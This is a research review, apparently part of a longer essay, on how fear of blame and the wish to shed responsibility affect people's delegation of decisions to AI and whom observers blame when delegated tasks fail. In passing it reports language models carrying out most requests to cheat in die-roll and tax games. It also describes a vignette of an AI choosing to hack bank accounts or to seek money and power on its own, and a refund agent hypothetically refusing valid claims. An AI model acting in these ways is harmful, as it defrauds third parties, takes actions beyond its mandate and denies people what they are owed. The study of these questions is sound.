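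The 11 physicians in the study accepted that they would remain responsible, but some resented this because they did not control how the AI worked. A radiologist argued that if radiologists must still supervise everything and remain responsible, "then it's not worth the money." By this argument, checking the AI takes about as much effort as reading the scan, so delegating gains nothing. Another radiologist said that AI had not shortened the time spent on each scan, yet described pressure to adopt it anyway for fear of being left behind. Patients' expectations may therefore limit AI to an advisory role, with a physician repeating much of its work, more than they keep it out of hospitals.

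### How much accountability counts beside other reasons

A person can worry about blame and still decide whether to delegate a task mainly by how good the AI is. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) was an early attempt to compare people's reasons for delegating tasks to AI or keeping them. Lubars and Tan collected 100 tasks, ranging from reading a bedtime story to diagnosing cancer, and asked roughly 1,000 US online workers to consider one task each. They chose how much of the task AI should do, from none to all, and rated it on items covering motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Half of the workers imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it.

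The table shows how strongly some of these ratings correlated with willingness to delegate. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Rating | Doing it oneself | Asking someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Trust that the AI fits one's interests and values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Task needs social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Task is enjoyable or meaningful | −0.10 | not asked |
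| Someone must be accountable for mistakes | not significant | −0.12 |

Trust in the AI's ability accounts for about 35% of the variation in the second group's answers, and accountability for about 1.5%. Neither the accountability result nor the enjoyment result remained significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran.

This does not show that accountability hardly matters, mainly because of how the survey measured it. Respondents rated whether "someone needs to be held accountable" if the task goes wrong. They did not say whether they expected to be that person, which is what should affect their decision. People also gave similar answers for very different tasks. For the 11 medical, hiring and criminal-justice tasks from the second group that Lubars and Tan describe in detail, the average accountability ratings were all between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5, although people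 were much more willing to involve AI in diagnosing flu than in explaining a cancer diagnosis to a patient. Lubars and Tan also mention that accountability might make some people keep a task and others look for somebody to share the blame. If so, the two effects could largely cancel out in a correlation.

The survey also dates from 2019, when most respondents had to imagine an AI that could do these tasks, so it is not surprising that their doubts about its ability dominated. But trust was still important in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, whose respondents evaluated AI agents in 2026. Each rated nine scenarios. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task, or expected to save money, and less if they feared their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy varied a great deal between scenarios, but it was not associated with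 how much people wanted to automate after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

The researchers did not ask respondents who would have to answer for the agent's mistakes. The closest they came was to list the possible consequences of AI errors and a wish for human judgement or oversight among the reasons for wanting little or no automation. Neither reason distinguishes fear of harm from fear of blame. A person might want to check an agent's advice about medication because a mistake could make them ill, whoever was at fault. Many of the scenarios also involved private matters, such as recipes and home heating, where people have no manager or client to answer to.

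Respondents who wanted at least some automation described in writing how the AI should do the task. In about 48% of their answers, they asked it to do the task or produce the result by itself, and in 66% they asked for help or suggestions (an answer could include both). In only 8.8% did they explicitly keep the right to review, approve or override its work. If many of them worried about answering for mistakes, more might have mentioned it unprompted.

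### When the agent acts without asking

People's reactions can change when they encounter an actual agent. The 20 computer science students in *Assistant or Actor?* objected to unauthorised actions even when they liked the results. They trusted the agent least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. On a five-point scale, their trust averaged 3.10 for this task, and their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, the highest of the five tasks. They did not react the same way when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes.

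The researchers say the difference arises because an email cannot be recalled and other people see it. Fear of blame would produce much the same pattern, since a professor who receives a clumsy email will hold the student responsible for it. The submission task also differed in that the agent only had to identify the right file and check that nothing was missing, so the student could still look at the file before handing anything in.

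The study cannot separate these explanations. After each task, the students rated success, trust, usefulness, transparency, and how much they wanted to supervise, approve and verify the agent's work. None of the ratings concerned blame or who would have to answer for a mistake. The agent used a test email account and invented documents, so the students had little reason to fear a real professor's reaction. They also had to use the agent for every task, so the study recorded how they felt about delegating but could not show whether they would have refused.

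An experiment could separate the two motives by varying what the professor knows. Half of the emails would carry a note saying that an AI agent had sent them before the student could read them. Students who mainly feared blame should mind less if their email carried the note, while those who objected to losing control would have as much reason to complain as before.

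## When AI offers a way to shed responsibility

Expecting blame can also make people delegate more. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. Two economists varied whether anyone could punish the person who delegated.

### Letting someone else make the unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first and second players 9 points each and the two receivers 1 each. The first player could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. The second player had no special skill or information and stood to gain just as much from the unfair split, so the usual reasons for delegating did not apply.

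In some groups, one of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. The receivers said in advance what they would do in each possible case. When the split was unfair, they mostly punished whoever had chosen it:

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
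| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating therefore cut the first player's punishment for an unfair split by about 70%. The share of first players who delegated was 17% when nobody could punish and 56% when the receivers could. The rules were otherwise the same, so avoiding punishment was probably the motive for most of the extra delegation, although there were only about 35 first players in each version. After punishment, first players who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the receivers continued to spare the delegators.

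Delegation hardly changed how often the receivers got a fair split. When punishment was possible but delegation was not, 63% of first players chose the fair split. When both were possible, only 28% chose it themselves, but enough second players chose it after delegation to bring the total to 61%.

An AI agent has no points to lose, so it is unclear how well it could replace the second player. Bartling and Fischbacher came closest to testing this when they let first players delegate to a computerised die with a known 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 when the first player chose it directly. Delegating to the die reduced punishment about half as much as delegating to a person, and 39% of first players used the die. Oexl and Grossman (2013) similarly found that an intermediary who could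 only pick between two unfair outcomes still drew extra punishment, but one who merely started a random draw did not. Blame seems to shift more easily to a delegate that appears to make a choice.

Bartling and Fischbacher's measure divides responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. In their experiment, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved and 40% after a first player delegated. The second player's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. If the receivers had guessed these rates correctly, the first player would have been responsible for 1 of the 61 percentage points, or less than 2%. The receivers were harsher, and gave delegators a quarter of the punishment. Chance bears no responsibility in this measure, so someone who makes an unfair outcome more likely by rolling a die is responsible for all of it. By the same measure,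 the employee in the refund case would bear almost no responsibility for a wrong refund if her manager thought of the AI agent as a colleague, but could bear all of it if he thought of the agent as a die.

### Delegating a donation

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) compared how often people delegate a moral decision to an AI and to another person. Participants chose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. The net was the default. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect anyone's pay. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to either an AI or another participant, depending on their group. Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

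The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. The second had about 4,800 participants from Germany and the US, roughly half of whom only imagined the decision.

| | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a human |
|---|---|---|
| First study, real donation | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| Second study, everyone | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study, imagined donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

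Participants might have avoided the human delegate because they did not want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 people, telling some that the other participant had already decided and would not have to do anything. The reassurance made no real difference. With it, 11.6% delegated to a human, and without it 11% did, compared with 18.6% when the delegate was an AI.

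Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Hüholt and Szech had predicted the increase but not the decrease. They suggest that if a human has to decide, people feel they should do it themselves, because a stranger has no better claim to make a moral choice. An AI can seem like a different and possibly better way of deciding, which makes delegating easier to justify.

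Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and how strongly they felt a moral duty to decide. People who delegated to a human scored 0.76 lower on average than people who kept the decision, and people who delegated to an AI scored 1.00 lower. But the two groups of delegators scored nearly the same, 3.21 with a human delegate and 3.13 with an AI. About two thirds of the difference between the two gaps arises because people who declined to use the AI felt more responsible than people who declined to use a human. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that delegating may not have lowered anyone's sense of responsibility, since people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

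An earlier paper, *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), reports an experiment in which people divided money jointly with either a human or a machine. The type of partner did not affect how responsible or guilty they felt. This may be because they could not hand the decision over completely.

Nobody in the donation studies could question or punish a participant, so the studies concern how morally responsible people feel, not accountability in Bovens's sense. If delegating to an AI also eases guilt, the refund employee has one less reason to avoid a bad agent.

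### The reasons people gave

Few people who delegated to an AI said they did so to shed responsibility, which is odd if people use AI for that purpose. When delegators in the first study explained their choice in their own words, 19% of those who chose the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who chose a human. The most common reason for choosing the AI, given by 44%, was that it would make a better decision. Only 4% of those who chose a human said the same of the human.

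The 44% is 12 of the 27 people who delegated to a human, and the 19% is 13 of the 68 who delegated to the AI. The researchers had offered each kind of delegate to about 400 participants, so in both cases about 3% of participants delegated and said they wanted to shed responsibility. The percentage was lower for the AI because many more people delegated to it for other reasons. In the second study, where delegators picked their reasons from a list, they chose shedding responsibility about as often for an AI as for a human. They chose it more often when the donation was imaginary, perhaps because it is easier to admit to when no child is affected.

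Hüholt and Szech suspect that "the AI will decide better" is partly an excuse that people come to believe. In the second study, everyone rated AI's ability to make moral decisions. People who could only delegate to a human gave it an average of 2.47 out of 5, whether or not the donation was real. People who could delegate to the AI gave it 2.63 when the donation was imaginary and 2.81 when it was real. The researchers had assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups' opinions of AI should have been about the same beforehand. On this account, people who face a real and uncomfortable choice raise their opinion of the AI so that they can hand the choice over with a clear conscience. Economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for ambiguity that lets people avoid doing what they think is right while still thinking well of themselves.

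Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the judgement of strangers, though some people may have expected something better.

The evidence for self-serving beliefs is suggestive, but the effect is small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. Participants rated the AI after choosing whether to delegate, so delegating may have improved their opinion of it, rather than the reverse. They may also have rated the AI more highly when the donation was real rather than imaginary because a university that lets an AI direct real donations is implicitly vouching for it. But such an endorsement should have raised ratings of the AI's ability to think more than ratings of its ability to feel. When the donation was real, people with the AI option also rated AI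 as slightly more capable of feelings such as compassion and guilt (1.83 instead of 1.70), but no more capable of thinking or planning.

Hüholt and Szech cite two other studies in which people divided responsibility with AI in self-serving ways. In Dong and Bocian (2024), participants held AI more responsible for misdeeds they had committed themselves than for other people's. Freisinger and Schneider (2024) studied a fictional layoff decision. People deciding on their own behalf were keener to delegate to AI than people deciding for someone else, and the main reason given in interviews for using AI was to relieve the burden of responsibility. The people whose jobs were at risk preferred a human to decide, except when the decision-maker was acting for someone else.

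### Getting a machine to do the dirty work

The donors in Karlsruhe could gain only peace of mind, but participants in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) could also gain money. Each had $10 to divide with a recipient and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but around 35% still chose to do so, and they gave the recipient significantly less than the others did.

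Tontrup and Sprigman found that participants with generous tendencies were more likely to involve the AI, as were participants who attributed more responsibility to it. This makes sense if the AI relieves guilt rather than simply attracting selfish people, because someone who doesn't mind keeping the money has no reason to wait for ChatGPT.

People can also use a machine to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. Those using the program were split into three groups, each with a different way to instruct it. One study required these groups to delegate, and another let them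 choose whether to.

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants, approximately |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Program, with a rule written for each possible roll | 75% |
| Program, trained on a set of examples the participant picked | 50% |
| Program, with a dial set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a two. With the dial, they could ask for more profit and leave the lying to the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, since people can avoid seeing themselves as having asked for it.

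The dial result looks more dramatic than it is. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is about the rate they observed. A participant who moved the dial one notch towards profit also counted as a partial cheat. However, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories. The drop from 95% to 75% does not have this problem, and it is harder to explain. People who wrote rules had to be just as explicit as people who lied in person, yet five times as many of them cheated, which the researchers had not expected.

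The study where delegation was optional gives the most direct evidence on whether people delegate more when it lets them shed responsibility. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when they could train the program or set the dial, because those methods gave them an excuse, but about half delegated with each method. The excuse changed what people asked the machine to do, but did not make them more likely to use it. People could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, so many may have delegated just to avoid a dull task.

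In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and large language models. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no significant difference between humans and machines. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money and had to declare it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted the machines to declare 82.9% of the income and the humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. One participant wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income," according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. Another, in the die-roll task, told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

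The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll task. These were models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may be out of date. It is harder to be vague with a human delegate, who might refuse or at least ask what the delegator means.

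If the shop's manager told the refund agent to keep costs down, the agent might start refusing valid claims, and the manager could say, perhaps sincerely, that he had never asked for that. But delegating to a machine can also make people behave more prosocially. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss.

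### Cover for judges

Bail hearings in Kentucky provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Judges at these hearings decide whether and on what terms to release defendants before trial. They had been receiving a risk score for each defendant, based on a short checklist reproduced in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). The recommendation added no information about the defendant beyond the score.

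Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that an algorithmic recommendation to be lenient increased judges' lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, everyone can see that the judge made a mistake, whereas nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. In a 2024 draft, Albright described the recommendation as "reputational cover" for these visible mistakes, since the judge can point out that the official system also favoured release.

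This is the best evidence that blame shifting affects professionals' decisions, but it has limits. Albright infers the judges' motive from their decisions, and they might also have followed a recommendation because it was a convenient default or a sign of what the state expects. The judges were taking advice rather than delegating the decision, and the advice came from a checklist far simpler than a modern AI system. Judges also differed in how they used the protection from blame that a recommendation offered, and they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

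A recommendation to detain someone has a different effect on blame, because releasing the defendant anyway creates evidence of a mistake, much like the contrary AI recommendation in Dai and Singh's model. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges may have followed the algorithm to protect themselves from blame, or they may have wanted to look tough and would have detained more people even without it. Either way, public scrutiny did not make them avoid the algorithm, contrary to what the fear of "political liability" described in the previous section would suggest.

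### Why an earlier study found the opposite

In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people were reluctant to let a machine do a task that affected someone else. Neither doubts about the machine's usefulness nor lower trust in it explained the reluctance. They concluded that people may simply dislike using machines for moral tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the donation studies, where people preferred the AI to a human.

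Hüholt and Szech emphasise the delegator's role. Much of the evidence for aversion, including *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), comes from asking people what they think of machines making moral decisions, which is easy to disapprove of when they don't have to make the decision themselves. Someone who does have to make an unpleasant choice has more reason to welcome help. The layoff study fits this explanation, since the people who had to decide and the people who might lose their jobs wanted different things. But the delegator's role cannot explain Gogoll and Uhl's result, because their participants were also deciding whether to delegate a task of their own.

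Real stakes don't explain it either. The decisions in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment affected how much money other people received. In Hüholt and Szech's second study, more people delegated to the AI than to a human even when the donation was imaginary, by about 5 percentage points. Real consequences widened that gap to 14 points.

Opacity is a more plausible explanation. The donors knew nothing about the AI, so they could imagine that it was wise. Participants in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) knew more. They solved logic puzzles that determined a third person's pay, and could let a human's or a machine's answers count instead. Before choosing, they saw a chart of how well the delegate performed, and Feier and colleagues had programmed the machine to do as well as the humans. Participants delegated to the machine about as often as to a human. The preference for the machine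 may have disappeared because nobody could pretend that it was better, but the tasks also differed, since puzzles have right answers and a choice between two charities does not.

Hüholt and Szech are a little inconsistent about opacity. They say ambiguity lets people inflate the AI's abilities, which implies that better information would reduce delegation. Yet they also expect information about how the AI works to make people trust it and delegate more, and therefore call their results a lower bound. Both effects are possible, and which is larger probably depends on how good the AI turns out to be. Explanations would also only help people who read them. In Hüholt's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), most participants chose to see an explanation of an AI's decision, but those who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to look, particularly when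 the AI had disagreed with them.

The date of the experiment may matter as much as any of this. Gogoll and Uhl's experiment took place years before ChatGPT, when few people had asked a machine for advice on a moral question. In Karlsruhe, 30 of the 68 students who delegated to the AI said it would decide better than they could. People may now have a higher opinion of AI for reasons that have nothing to do with shedding responsibility. However, a lack of trust did not explain the reluctance in 2018, so more trust would not necessarily remove it. Repeating the original experiment now would help to settle whether the date matters.

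Another difference between the two studies is that observers evaluated the delegators in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, but nobody judged the donors in Karlsruhe. Gogoll and Uhl's observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a human. If people like to shed responsibility but expect others to disapprove, they could prefer the machine when nobody is judging them and avoid it when somebody is. They may be wrong to expect disapproval, since Feier and colleagues later found that people punished delegators less for a bad outcome if the delegate was a machine.

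## Whom observers blame when a delegated task fails

Someone deciding whether to delegate a task to AI may overestimate or underestimate how much others will blame her if it fails. In experiments, observers blame the human more if she ordered the harmful act, if the AI seems to have had little freedom, or if she rejected AI advice that turned out to be right. They blame her less, but usually still somewhat, if the AI chose the harmful method itself or if somebody else is also at fault, such as a developer who skipped safety tests.

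### Punishing people who delegate

*Hiding Behind Machines*, the puzzle experiment described in the previous section, is the most direct test because its 149 participants could change the pay of someone whose delegate had failed. Participants first chose between their own answers and those of a delegate, which was a person for some and a machine for others. The computer then picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and a third person earned a bonus if the answer that counted was right.

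Everyone also evaluated the participant whose choice affected their own bonus. Before learning what had happened, they said how much they would add to or take from that person's pay in each possible case, up to 40 units (€4). The table shows the average amounts added.

| | Used own answer | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, human delegate available | 7.29 | 8.26 | +0.97 |
| Failure, machine delegate available | 8.53 | 12.96 | +4.43 |
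| Success, human delegate available | 20.28 | 20.94 | +0.66 |
| Success, machine delegate available | 23.78 | 27.00 | +3.22 |

All the averages are positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. Only the 4.43-unit difference is statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

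The data do not establish this, because a significant result for machines and a non-significant one for humans does not prove that the two differ. Proving that would require a test of the gap between the two differences, which is 3.46 units, and the published paper reports no such test. Its p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 units for the gap, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.2. A gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if people treated both kinds of delegate alike. Participants also gave slightly more to people who delegated to a machine that succeeded, so they may have liked the idea of using the machine rather than being especially forgiving when it failed.

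A 2021 draft of *Hiding Behind Machines* described the result as people ridding themselves of guilt. The published version refers instead to punishment, which is what the experiment measured.

Delegating to a person gave almost no protection from blame here, although it cut punishment by about 70% in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. The delegates in that experiment deliberately chose an unfair split. The delegates in this one only got a puzzle wrong, so observers had no wrongdoer to blame instead of the person who delegated.

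If observers really are more lenient about machines, the participants did not take advantage of it. Of those offered a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those offered a human, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. They also had little to gain from the leniency, since they got about 42% of the puzzles wrong and an extra 4.43 units after a failure was therefore worth less than 20 cents on average. People might respond differently if their jobs were at stake.

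### Who chose the harmful method

The blame a user receives depends heavily on how much the AI decides for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people in the UK and US read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without blaming the other less.

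| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and power | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame score fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. In the third version, the user still scored 49 despite not having asked for money at all. Individual scores probably varied a lot around these averages. In an earlier run of the second version, the standard deviation of the user's score was about 35 points, so some people blamed the user heavily and others barely at all.

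The refund case is closest to the second version, since the employee set a legitimate goal and the agent worked out how to pursue it. Participants thought the user who only asked for money was much less able to foresee the harm than the one who ordered the hacking (42 compared with 81). But misreading a vague instruction is a more familiar AI error than robbing a bank, so the employee might get more blame than the user in the second version, particularly if she had seen the agent make similar mistakes before.

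In another experiment by Carro and Lagnado, the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. A person who was told to make money and chose hacking scored 94 for blame, 20 points more than an AI that made the same choice. A person who hacked accounts on the AI's explicit orders still scored 87, so the orders reduced blame only slightly. This suggests that delegating to an AI can protect people from blame better than taking its advice does, because a person who acts on advice still commits the act.

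Participants also held the user less responsible when the story included a developer. In one version, the developer had not run security tests that might have revealed the danger. The user's ratings fell significantly, even though the user had left the AI unsupervised, while the AI's ratings hardly changed. The user's ratings fell less when the user had explicitly ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored worrying test results. Participants seem to have shifted responsibility from the user to the developer rather than away from the AI.

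The user's blame also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user did the same thing in both versions. If this result holds up, people who delegate to a chain of agents may get less blame than people who delegate to one. However, Carro and Lagnado recruited people separately for each experiment, and the later groups were at least seven years older on average than the group in the table above, so comparisons between experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one.

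### Errors that a person and an AI share

The hacking stories make it clear who did what, but at work it is often hard to tell who made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four studies of this situation. About 1,800 people read about a team, either two people or a person and an AI, that processes bank loans. An investigation finds that the team made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but does not identify which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores gave more of it to the human.

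Observers gave the human a share of the blame roughly 7 to 13 points higher when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, for example, they gave the human 65 with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. The result was similar for a harmless-sounding error, in which the team put the wrong file numbers on applications and another team had to work overtime to fix them.

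Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague would have, and this statistically accounts for about 44% of the effect in the study that measured it. The researchers did not vary autonomy, so they cannot be sure it caused the effect. But Carro and Lagnado did vary it, and blame moved in the direction this explanation predicts. The two sets of results are compatible because an AI that decides to rob a bank seems to be acting freely, while one that processes loan applications seems to be following the bank's rules, so the person working with it seems to be the one with a choice.

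Participants had to split responsibility between the two team members, so they could give more to one only by giving less to the other, and they could not assign any to the bank or the developer. A larger share for the human could also still be less than half. In the first study, people who imagined working with the AI gave themselves an average of 48 out of 100, slightly less than they gave the AI.

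Blame may also depend on how human the AI seems. The PLOS press release *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* (2024) reports an experiment by Minjoo Joo in which participants blamed AI more when they thought its mind was more human-like. According to Carro and Lagnado, Joo also found that this reduced the accountability of the humans involved. In the loan studies, though, beliefs about the AI's mind did not explain how people divided responsibility. Giving the refund agent a friendly name and voice might shift some blame to it, but the evidence is too mixed to count on that.

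Coworkers seem to expect people to check what an AI gives them. Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, asked 341 business students in Singapore to work with a spreadsheet from an imaginary colleague called Alex, who had got help with the calculations from either ChatGPT or a friend. Half the students received a version with obvious mistakes, including misspelled months and unrealistic values. Across both versions, students held Alex more responsible when the help came from ChatGPT (5.20 on average) than when it came from a friend (4.87).

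Magni and Tang say that using AI increases the penalty for mistakes, but their evidence for this is indirect. Whether Alex got help from ChatGPT or a friend had no significant direct effect on how students evaluated Alex. But using ChatGPT made Alex seem more responsible, and students who held Alex more responsible marked bad work down more heavily. Bad work lowered Alex's rating by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and this indirect effect added only about 0.1. The comparison is also with a friend, who can take some of the blame, so it does not show whether Alex would have been better off working alone.

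### The person nearest to the failure

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can be blamed for failures over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but these operators protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while flying by hand. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but an account that stops at pilot error omits that they had to take over suddenly, in conditions where the autopilot normally did the flying and they had little practice.

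John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* puts the safety driver of an Uber self-driving test car in the same position. The car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. But the public did not direct all of its anger at the driver. Feier and colleagues note that people in Arizona attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash.

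Elish's cases show how a human operator can become the main target of blame, but a handful of famous accidents cannot show how often this happens. The experiments suggest that it should happen most when the automation looks like a tool that follows orders and observers see no other human involved. This would explain why operators in control rooms and cockpits are so exposed to blame, since the public sees them long before it learns anything about the designers.

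Office workers can face a milder version of the same problem. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems. Five worked at banks that let software approve or reject loans, and they had to explain the rejections. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another described two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other did not, and all he could tell them was that he was sorry.

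Two branch managers described bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters in which they thought the software had missed something important. They had few ways to record an exception or change the result. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record" because the bank has software make the decision but leaves a person to justify it. These workers had not chosen to delegate anything, unlike the refund employee, who decided to connect the agent to the payment system.

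In some other workplaces, people normally followed the AI and had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." If a hire turned out badly, a recruiter who had accepted the AI's recommendation could say that he had followed the usual process, while one who had overruled it would have to defend his own judgement.

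The interviews show who has to give explanations, not whom people blame. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers, who may have understood that the person at the desk had not made the decision. Facing an angry customer is still a burden, and the workers could not avoid it by blaming the software.

### What the public and jurors say they would do

An organisation that delegates decisions to AI may face more complaints than one that leaves them to staff. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 5,000 US adults. Respondents read about a well-qualified applicant who did not get a job, and an unemployed person whose valid claim for benefits was flagged as possible fraud and denied. For each case, the survey randomly assigned respondents to read that either an AI or humans had made the decision.

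| | Job, AI | Job, humans | Benefits, AI | Benefits, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the process was unfair | 65% | 23% | 70% | 42% |
| Of those, likely to complain or appeal | 49% | 46% | 87% | 80% |
| Of those, likely to sue | 25% | 28% | 43% | 41% |
| Of those, likely to join a class action | 48% | 42% | 61% | 56% |

Among people who thought the process was unfair, willingness to sue alone did not differ significantly between the AI and human decisions, though people were somewhat more willing to join a class action when the AI decided. But many more people thought the AI's decision was unfair. Multiplying the percentage who thought the process was unfair by the percentage of those people who said they would probably sue gives about 16% of everyone who read about the AI rejecting the applicant, compared with 6% for the human decision. For the benefits claim, the figures are 30%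 for the AI and 17% for the human.

Respondents were reacting to imagined situations, and many who said they would sue would give up once they saw the cost. Treyger and colleagues also asked whether respondents would sue, not which person or company they would hold responsible. The results suggest that an employer can't count on AI to deflect complaints, but they are little evidence of how much people would blame the individual employee.

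People may feel less moral outrage at an unfair decision when a machine makes it, though they can still want it overturned. Feier and colleagues cite work by Bigman and others in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. The RAND respondents mainly objected that the AI would make mistakes and was not transparent, and they did not consistently rate it as more or less biased than the humans.

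After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa publicly blamed its automated booking system. The 2021 draft of *Hiding Behind Machines* recounts that this did little to calm the public, and that the head of Germany's competition authority said "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

Physicians who use AI also risk having jurors compare their decisions with its recommendations. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Accepting a recommendation of standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care and providing standard care instead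 gave no similar protection.

In an experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This is close to what the psychiatrists interviewed earlier feared. The physicians in both experiments took advice but made the final decision themselves, so jurors might react differently to a physician who had delegated the whole task.

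### Judging oneself more leniently

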